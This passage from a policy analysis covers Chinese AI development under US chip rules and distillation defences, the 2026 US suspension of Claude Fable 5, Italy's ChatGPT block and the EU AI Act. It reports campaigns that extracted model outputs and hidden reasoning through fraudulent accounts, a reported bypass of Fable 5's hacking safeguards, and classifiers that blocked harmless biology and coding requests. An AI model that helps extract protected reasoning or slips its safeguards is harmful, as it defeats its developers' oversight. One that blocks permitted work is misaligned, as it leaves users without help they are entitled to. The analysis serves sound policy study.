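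Censorship can also give firms a product to sell. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in a separate paper also called *AI-tocracy*, analyse an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sold. This is the closest parallel in text processing to the facial-recognition contracts, though better censorship filters have fewer uses outside censorship than better face trackers have outside policing.

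### From faces to language models

The facial-recognition firms gained because the state was a large customer and held data they could not get elsewhere. Both reasons apply much less to language models.

The Chinese state already uses language models. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, China's leaders encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster in critical infrastructure. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how the authorities use language models and other AI to automate censorship, extend surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. This is evidence of use, but it doesn't show how much the state spends. Nobody appears to have published a count of language-model contracts for 2025 or 2026 like the one for facial recognition, or traced what the winning firms built afterwards.

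Even many contracts might do little for the leading language-model developers. A police force can download DeepSeek's weights for free and pay another company to install them, whereas a facial-recognition contract usually paid the firm that developed the software. Language-model developers also have a much larger market among the general public.

The bigger difference between facial recognition and language models is the data they learn from. Street video helps a firm to recognise faces, but language models learn mainly from public text and tasks with checkable answers, and Chinese police have no special supply of either. Police records of what people say would also have the problem Yang describes, because people who know that the state is listening are careful about what they say.

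Government data could still help with specialised models. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80 per cent of the country's data. Hospital or court records might ease Chinese developers' shortage of specialised post-training material and help them build better medical or legal assistants, but they would be unlikely to close a gap in general ability.

A government could provide such data without repressing anyone. Beraja and colleagues give the example of Britain's National Health Service, which signed a contract with Amazon for AI medical services. The researchers expected these services to require access to patient data.

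## Chip rules, distillation and export licences in 2026

Developers of language models need chips far more than they need police data, and in November 2026 the United States made chips harder to get. Later that month Reuters reported that Z.ai had missed the date for its next flagship model and that Moonshot AI might take twice as long as usual to produce its own. Reuters' sources blamed American limits on renting chips and American companies' defences against distillation. The report does not mention China's content review. It is unusually specific evidence about what holds Chinese developers back, but it relies on estimates by a few anonymous insiders.

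### The American rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, already required a licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that the export rules did not apply to selling computing capacity, because the seller sends its customer no goods, software or technology. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on rented Nvidia chips in Indonesia without importing any.

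A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this route. Its purpose, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), is to stop companies getting round existing controls through data centres in third countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An operator that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence.

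The unit multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, which together perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The largest Chinese training runs have used around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026). At full speed, 750 H100s would need about ten months for such a run, and chips operate well below full speed in real training. A developer under the limit can adapt a model or serve some customers but cannot pre-train a flagship model quickly enough to compete.

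Splitting work between sites does not get around the limit, which covers linked data centres as a group. Using a foreign intermediary does not avoid the rule either, since it also applies when someone uses the computing power to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A developer could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, which would be enough for experiments. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

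Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule had cut off little computing power by early December. VOA (2026) reported that operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, which BIS will decide case by case. But companies were already reacting. The Reuters article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites press reports that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries.

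The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over rented computing, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. American policy both tightened and loosened during the year. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the rules on selling Nvidia's H200, a more capable chip than the H100, to China by moving these sales to case-by-case review.

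### Distillation and the defences against it

Distillation is a common and often legitimate technique. The American think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its own premium image generator into smaller models. The dispute concerns developers who train on a competitor's answers without permission. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so Chinese developers who want Claude's answers must get them through intermediaries or fake accounts.

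In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. By September the figure had grown to about 190 million. The totals below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and the daily averages are calculated as if the campaigns by Alibaba and Moonshot lasted all three months.

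| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused six Chinese companies by name of mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

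The exchanges show that Chinese developers wanted Claude's answers, but not how much the answers improved their models. Moonshot had China's best results in 2026 with about a seventh of Alibaba's exchanges, so the number of exchanges alone explains little about performance. Some exchanges may have had no effect on training, because Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed customers' questions to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. Anthropic sells competing models and is the only source for these counts. It found in its own experiments that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than the developers collected.

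Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's strength, and in July it told China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not yet confirm that Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

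OpenAI later said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working that a model does before it answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that use was heaviest on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users made 16,000 requests, and that not every attempt succeeded. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, the model Kratsios was complaining about, on 16 July, so the requests on those two days cannot have contributed to it, though they could have helped its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers who found that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning, warned in The Stack's *Stolen valor* that there was no proof that developers had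 trained on recovered reasoning.

Both companies strengthened their defences during the year. Anthropic began summarising Claude's reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training. It also began requiring suspicious accounts to prove their identity and improved its software for detecting extraction attempts. OpenAI closed a loophole that had let people recover hidden reasoning and added checks that hold back output likely to reveal that reasoning.

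These defences have led some Chinese developers to distil from other models. Anthropic reports that Z.ai stopped trying to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. Moonshot has begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead, according to a Reuters source. Developers can also switch quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* records that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected its effort within 24 hours. A defence by one company therefore hinders Chinese developers less than a defence by all the leading companies would.

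### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, two people told Reuters. One of them said Z.ai delayed it partly to improve safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but this person thought the new computing rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. That would make the model two to four months late, or more.

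The rule cannot have caused the original delay, because it took effect in the month when the model was due. The source also described distillation as only part of the cause. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model underlying GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in November. Training a much larger model often takes longer than planned.

A person who knows Moonshot's operations said the company's usual gap of six months between major models could grow to twelve or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 might not arrive until the middle of 2027. A six-month gap after Kimi K3 would have put it in January, so the delay would be about half a year.

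The six-month baseline comes from the gaps between three major releases: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, also counted as a major model, the latest gap would be three months. Losing all foreign computing is the worst case, since BIS may grant some licences. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. Neither company answered Reuters' questions about the delays, and Moonshot's public denial covers distillation but not the forecast.

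Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that he expects defences against distillation to slow post-training for intermediate releases first, and limits on foreign computing to slow the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Z.ai's releases only partly fit this, since it released the intermediate GLM-5.4 in November while its flagship was delayed.

The delays are about as long as the several months that some companies waited for content review in 2023, but they come before a model is finished rather than after. A company waiting for review can still use its model internally, so each month lost to a chip shortage probably does more harm. Unlike the 2023 waits, however, the longest delays of 2026 are still predictions. No one has counted the companies affected in either year, so the average delays cannot be compared.

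### China's draft export catalogue

China also proposed restrictions on its own developers. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 entries, many related to AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. ChinaTalk reports that 14 of the new entries would be bans and 26 would require licences.

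The entry on large models covers weights and private know-how, such as source code and training methods. It would apply to a model that meets any one of three tests:

- training with at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- "global leading capability", which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. Four had passed the second, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The third test is the hardest to predict because the draft names no ranking body and allows rankings by overall performance, number of uses, training efficiency and other measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have passed on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch, when only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, but not on Agent Arena, where it came thirteenth.

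The draft is not yet law, but an interim rule took effect immediately. Exporters of any of the 40 technologies must first register the transaction with the Ministry of Commerce. Exporting includes selling ownership, licensing the technology abroad and passing control of it to a foreign company. ChinaTalk links the last of these to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new system, moving abroad would not free such a company from the export rules.

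It is less clear whether publishing weights counts as an export. The registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which could mean open-weight releases. On 4 November, under the interim system, Moonshot was still able to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is above the size threshold. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before it becomes final. GLM-5.5 would also be above the threshold, so Z.ai may need a Chinese licence to publish it if American restrictions delay it until the catalogue is in force.

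The draft would not stop a company from training a model in China and selling it to Chinese customers, so it directly affects foreign sales and openness. It could slow development indirectly if companies stop publishing. Chinese developers learn from one another's public work, as when Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's method for processing long texts more cheaply, according to Chan. Founders who cannot sell to foreign buyers may also find it harder to attract investors.

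### Less hacking ability in new models

The draft would also ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with weaker offensive hacking skills and better defensive ones. Alibaba also released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights.

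The draft may not have caused these changes. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro only a week after the draft appeared, leaving little time to respond, and Alibaba already had closed models. The risk of misuse also gave companies a reason to make the changes. Hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models would soon be able to do real harm. American companies have restricted their most capable hacking models for the same reason.

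It is also uncertain how much ability the models lost. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome, Moonshot reported a score for Kimi K3.1 Pro more than twice the one British and American testers had measured for Kimi K3. Moonshot may have tested a version without the restrictions, or trained the model to refuse requests without removing the skill. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing hacking material from training data was a good compromise but could not eliminate the risk.

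Removing material on hacking could make a model worse at programming, because fixing security flaws takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them. Political filtering seems less risky, since programming rarely requires knowledge of events such as the Tiananmen crackdown. But no one has published a comparison of these models with and without the hacking material, so the effect on development is unknown.

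### Capital, talent and efficient engineering

Some analysts think outside restrictions and copying explain only part of China's progress. Sheehan credits talent and large companies, while Chan emphasises efficient engineering. In his testimony to Congress, Chan describes three ways Chinese developers get more from fewer chips. Many of their models activate only part of the network for each piece of text. Newer designs, including Moonshot's, cut the memory needed for long documents. Developers also store parameters as shorter, less precise numbers, though too little precision makes a model worse.

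Chan argues that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent", and points to Chinese papers that American researchers recognise as real advances. Moonshot's explanation of Kimi K3 fits this view, as does Z.ai's claim that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. The claim about GLM-5.4 is Z.ai's own assessment.

Just Security disagrees, concluding from the disclosures of February 2026 that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". Both positions can be true, because a company can design an efficient model and then train it on a rival model's answers. Chan himself lists distillation, chip smuggling and rented computing among the likely reasons why Chinese developers stayed close behind. Nobody has published a comparison of one Chinese model trained with and without copied answers, which would show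 how much engineering and distillation each contributed.

Capital is the weakest of the three explanations for why China has been catching up. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than Alibaba plans to invest over three years. Unlike many companies in smaller countries, China's large companies could afford to build competitive models, but they had less money than their American rivals throughout. Shortages of capital and chips both help explain why China trails.

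American controls may also have strengthened China's own chipmakers. Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had supplied at least 90 per cent before 2023. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term and China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can support long training runs.

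The new rule should make these explanations easier to test. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to train on its chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind the other two in 2027, that would be evidence that computing power was the constraint. If all four slow down together, the cause is more likely to be the defences against distillation or something else that affects the whole industry, such as stricter content review. Four companies are too few to rule out luck, and Z.ai's missed date shows that developers less exposed to the rule can also run late.

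## The American suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department also applied export controls to an American developer, Anthropic. It restricted two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials were worried about hacking rather than speech, but the case ended with tighter limits on what the model would answer. Because the exact dates are known, the case is also a good test of how much a sudden halt sets a developer back.

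### From the testing order to the shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order on voluntary testing of AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to be covered. Developers of those models can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".

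The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though many reports described them as a period before public release. If a company gave its partners three weeks of early access, the government's access could start 51 days before the public launch.

The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence. In a social media post, the White House said it was not overseeing AI models because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

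Agencies had 60 days to set up the programme. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seven days into that period, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any "foreign person" could use either model, in any country. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both. Its other models stayed available.

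On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave an explanation later, writing on 13 June that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. He said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had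 been jailbroken* (2026).

A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Several people told Fox Business that the government had made clear to the company that this launch would be the first test of the June order.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness, which had exposed minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. A source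 close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything, and that officials, without giving details, had first asked it to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

Nobody outside those calls can tell which account of them is right, but the dispute about danger is easier to judge. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. It also said that researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described CAISI's opinion accurately, this weakens the government's case, because Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses such risks. But Anthropic did produce a fix within weeks, which is what Sacks said officials had wanted.

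Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to.

The legal basis was also doubtful. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people using Fable 5 receive answers to their questions and never see the model's weights or code. The essay suggests that the department could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

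Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order. A developer that declines the voluntary test therefore risks a compulsory shutdown.

### What stopped and what carried on

The directive stopped sales and customer use of two models for 18 days. The suspension was much shorter than the two months Beijing officials gave as their average review time, but it came without warning and affected a product already in use. Firms that had built Fable 5 into their own software had to switch to another model.

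There is no comparable evidence that the directive delayed Anthropic's next model. It restricted access to two finished models but did not restrict the company's chips, data or training runs. It was most likely to slow research by preventing foreign staff from using the company's strongest models in their work. Anthropic did not say in either statement how many people this affected or whether any project stopped. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models altogether, but left this out of the June order because of industry objections, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Such a ban would have affected model building much more directly.

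The safeguards also took up engineers' time. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on them by moving people from other teams, and during the suspension it trained a new filter. Afterwards it promised the government dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. These resources could have gone into new models, though the largest known transfer of staff came before the directive.

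The suspension probably did not delay later releases by long. Claude Opus 5 was in service by 7 August, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) dates the launch of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to 1 September, twelve weeks after their predecessors. Without the suspension, Anthropic might have launched those two models two or three weeks earlier. A delay of that length would make the measured American lead look smaller even if training had not slowed.

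Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The technology analyst David Linthicum had warned in Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July, so the model's delay was a matter of weeks.

### The argument about the sales window

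While the models were offline, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an argument by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball that such delays threaten the whole business of building frontier models. Developers earn back much of their enormous training costs in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window". Ball added that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve about 100 approved firms.

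Ball had an interest in the outcome because he had announced that month that he was joining OpenAI, but people with different aims share his premise. Schneier (2026) also writes in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that models lose their value within months, leaving companies little time to make a profit.

Fable 5's window was roughly the 84 days between its launch and its successor's, and the controls covered 18 of them, or 21 per cent. That is a large share, but sales do not stop when a successor appears, and the government was holding back one of Anthropic's main rivals for part of the same period.

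The loss is hard to find in the company's results.

| Measure | Before the suspension | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April–June | $10.9 billion (company's forecast) | About $11.6 billion |
| Yearly revenue at the current pace | $47 billion (May) | Over $65 billion (by mid-August) |
| FutureSearch's forecast of that pace for May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Date of pricing Anthropic's share offering | 20 December (FutureSearch's forecast) | 18 November (actual) |

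Fortune (2026) gives the forecast for April to June, and Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* gives the pace in August. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts revenue from July to September at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent on the previous quarter, which implies $11.6 billion for April to June. Anthropic therefore seems to have beaten a forecast made before the suspension, although all 18 days of the suspension fell in that quarter. It might have beaten the forecast by more if Fable 5 had been on sale throughout.

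Growth did slow after June, compared with the previous quarter, when revenue more than doubled. Customers who left during the shutdown could be part of the reason. Zvi offers other explanations, including unpopular Opus models, a strong new rival from OpenAI and Fable's rules on storing customers' data. Anthropic had chosen before the directive to keep data for 30 days to help it detect misuse.

A delay in income slows the next model only if the developer is short of money, and Anthropic was not. On 30 June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. At that quarter's average rate, its total revenue for 18 days would have been about $2.3 billion, less than 2 per cent of those holdings. The actual loss was smaller because customers could use its other models. A start-up with one product and a few months' cash would be much more exposed to Ball's problem.

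The suspension made Anthropic's future less certain. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimated that the chance of a share offering by late May 2027 had fallen from 88 to 78 per cent. Its pessimistic valuation of the company fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the controls ended. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar actions could happen again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). An 18-day interruption is too short to test Ball's point about data centres, which concerns this longer-term risk.

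### Harmless requests that the safeguards blocked

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as risky. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The system notifies users when this happens and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

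This is a content restriction that a company adopted under government pressure. Like the live filters on Chinese chatbots, it affects the service rather than the model.

Some users also complained in July that Fable 5 would not answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The directive did not cause these refusals. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because it feared someone could use it to develop a biological weapon. At launch the model also gave poorer answers about how to build powerful AI models, a limit that could hinder AI researchers elsewhere.

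Anthropic has since loosened both kinds of block. On 7 August it cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, though professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 blocks 60 per cent fewer harmless cybersecurity requests, partly because the company now lets the model look for software flaws. By then, programmers had worked with the stricter filter for two months, more than three times as long as the shutdown lasted.

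These percentages show the improvement but not how many requests were blocked before it. An 85 per cent cut would reduce 200 blocked requests per thousand to 30, or 10 to 1.5, and Anthropic did not say which is closer to the actual rate.

### The order against "woke AI"

The clearest American rule about the opinions of AI systems applies to what the government buys. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, one of three orders that accompanied his AI Action Plan, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump said it banned the government from buying AI "infused with partisan bias", CIO Dive reported. The plan, which Ball mainly drafted, calls for frontier models bought by the government to reflect "objective truth" rather than ideological bias imposed from above, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

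"Objective truth" is as hard to test as the "true and accurate" output that China's regulator demanded in its 2023 draft and then dropped. But a Chinese developer that fails the review cannot offer its chatbot to the public, while an American developer that fails to meet the purchasing rule loses only government customers.

A purchasing rule could still shape the models the public uses if a developer decides that one version for all customers is cheaper than a separate one for the government. The retraining of DeepSeek-R1 suggests that changing a model's political answers would reduce its general ability only slightly.

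Anthropic's dispute with the government gives some idea of what losing federal customers costs. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to provide a model without limits on its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic said the measures could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, yet its sales more than doubled in the following quarter. The dispute was not about political bias, and a developer that relied more on government contracts would have suffered more.

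## Europe's rules and Italy's ChatGPT block

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023, ten days longer than Claude Fable 5 was offline in 2026. The Italian authorities were worried about privacy, not hacking or speech. The block is useful evidence because economists could make daily and weekly comparisons between Italian programmers and those in neighbouring countries who still had access.

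### The Italian order

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered a temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of personal data in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). Ten days earlier, a data breach had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data. The articles listed in DataGuidance's *Italy* cover matters such as the legal basis for using data, what people must be told and the protection of children.

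The Garante restricted the use of data, and OpenAI then withdrew ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

On 12 April the authority set out its terms in a notice, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, ask users' age, and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to let people object to such use and correct or erase false statements that ChatGPT made about them. Only the demand about false statements applied to the chatbot's answers, and it concerned accuracy about individuals rather than opinions. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

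The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. The court found that Italy had no authority to judge the company, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

### What Italian programmers lost

Three papers estimate the block's effect by applying difference-in-differences to public GitHub activity. Two are versions of the same project by Kreitmeir and Raschky. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported their first results while the block was still in force, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) replaced it. The third paper is *Beyond Code* (2025), by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues.

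| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | About 8,000 | About 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Main period | 2 working days before and after | 4 working days before and after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Overall effect | Software releases down about 50% among users with an employer or other affiliation | No clear change in output | Output down 6.4% |
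| Less experienced programmers | No significant change for accounts created after 2016; fewer releases among users with 15 followers or fewer | About 10% more likely to produce something, for two days | Output down 15.2% |

The 50 per cent fall in the first paper is the most striking number but also the weakest. It applies to releases, which are finished versions of software that others can install, and these are rare. On an average day about 2.4 per cent of these users published one, and the block cut that by 1.2 percentage points. There was no significant change in broader measures of output or among users who listed no affiliation. The effect disappeared within three working days.

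In their later paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the block helped less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. They suggest that ChatGPT gave wrong answers that beginners could not spot. Kabir and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found errors in 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions. Experienced programmers became about 39 per cent less likely to close an issue, such as a reported bug, on a given day. This result was only marginally significant, and not significant at all once Kreitmeir and Raschky allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

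Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners. In their data, the least experienced quarter lost the most, and the other three quarters had no significant loss. The conflict must come partly from the measures and the samples. One paper measures whether a programmer did anything on a given day, and the other measures how much they did. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the conflict to the longer period, but they got much the same results from the first week alone, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change in that week.

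The margin of error on the 6.4 per cent estimate runs from about 2 to 10 per cent. The loss varied from week to week, at about 8 per cent in the first, 3 in the second, 1 in the third and 7 in the fourth.

Some Italians got round the block. On the first working day, the popularity of Google searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, and over the week the use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent. Both papers therefore probably understate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a code-completion assistant. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in programming languages with and without Copilot support, which suggests that few people switched to it.

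Judging by Italy's four-week block, programmers probably depended on ChatGPT a little in 2023. A block that short cannot show what happens when firms stop relying on a service they might lose, or when domestic rivals have years to fill the gap, as they have had in China. The studies also measure the effects on people who use AI rather than on those who build it. Models have become far better at programming since 2023, so the same block today would probably do more harm.

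### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. An amending law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed some of those stages. The position in December 2026 is as follows, based mainly on Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, such as social scoring |
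| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can fine those developers; chatbots must say that they are AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on sexual images of real people without consent and on child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices |

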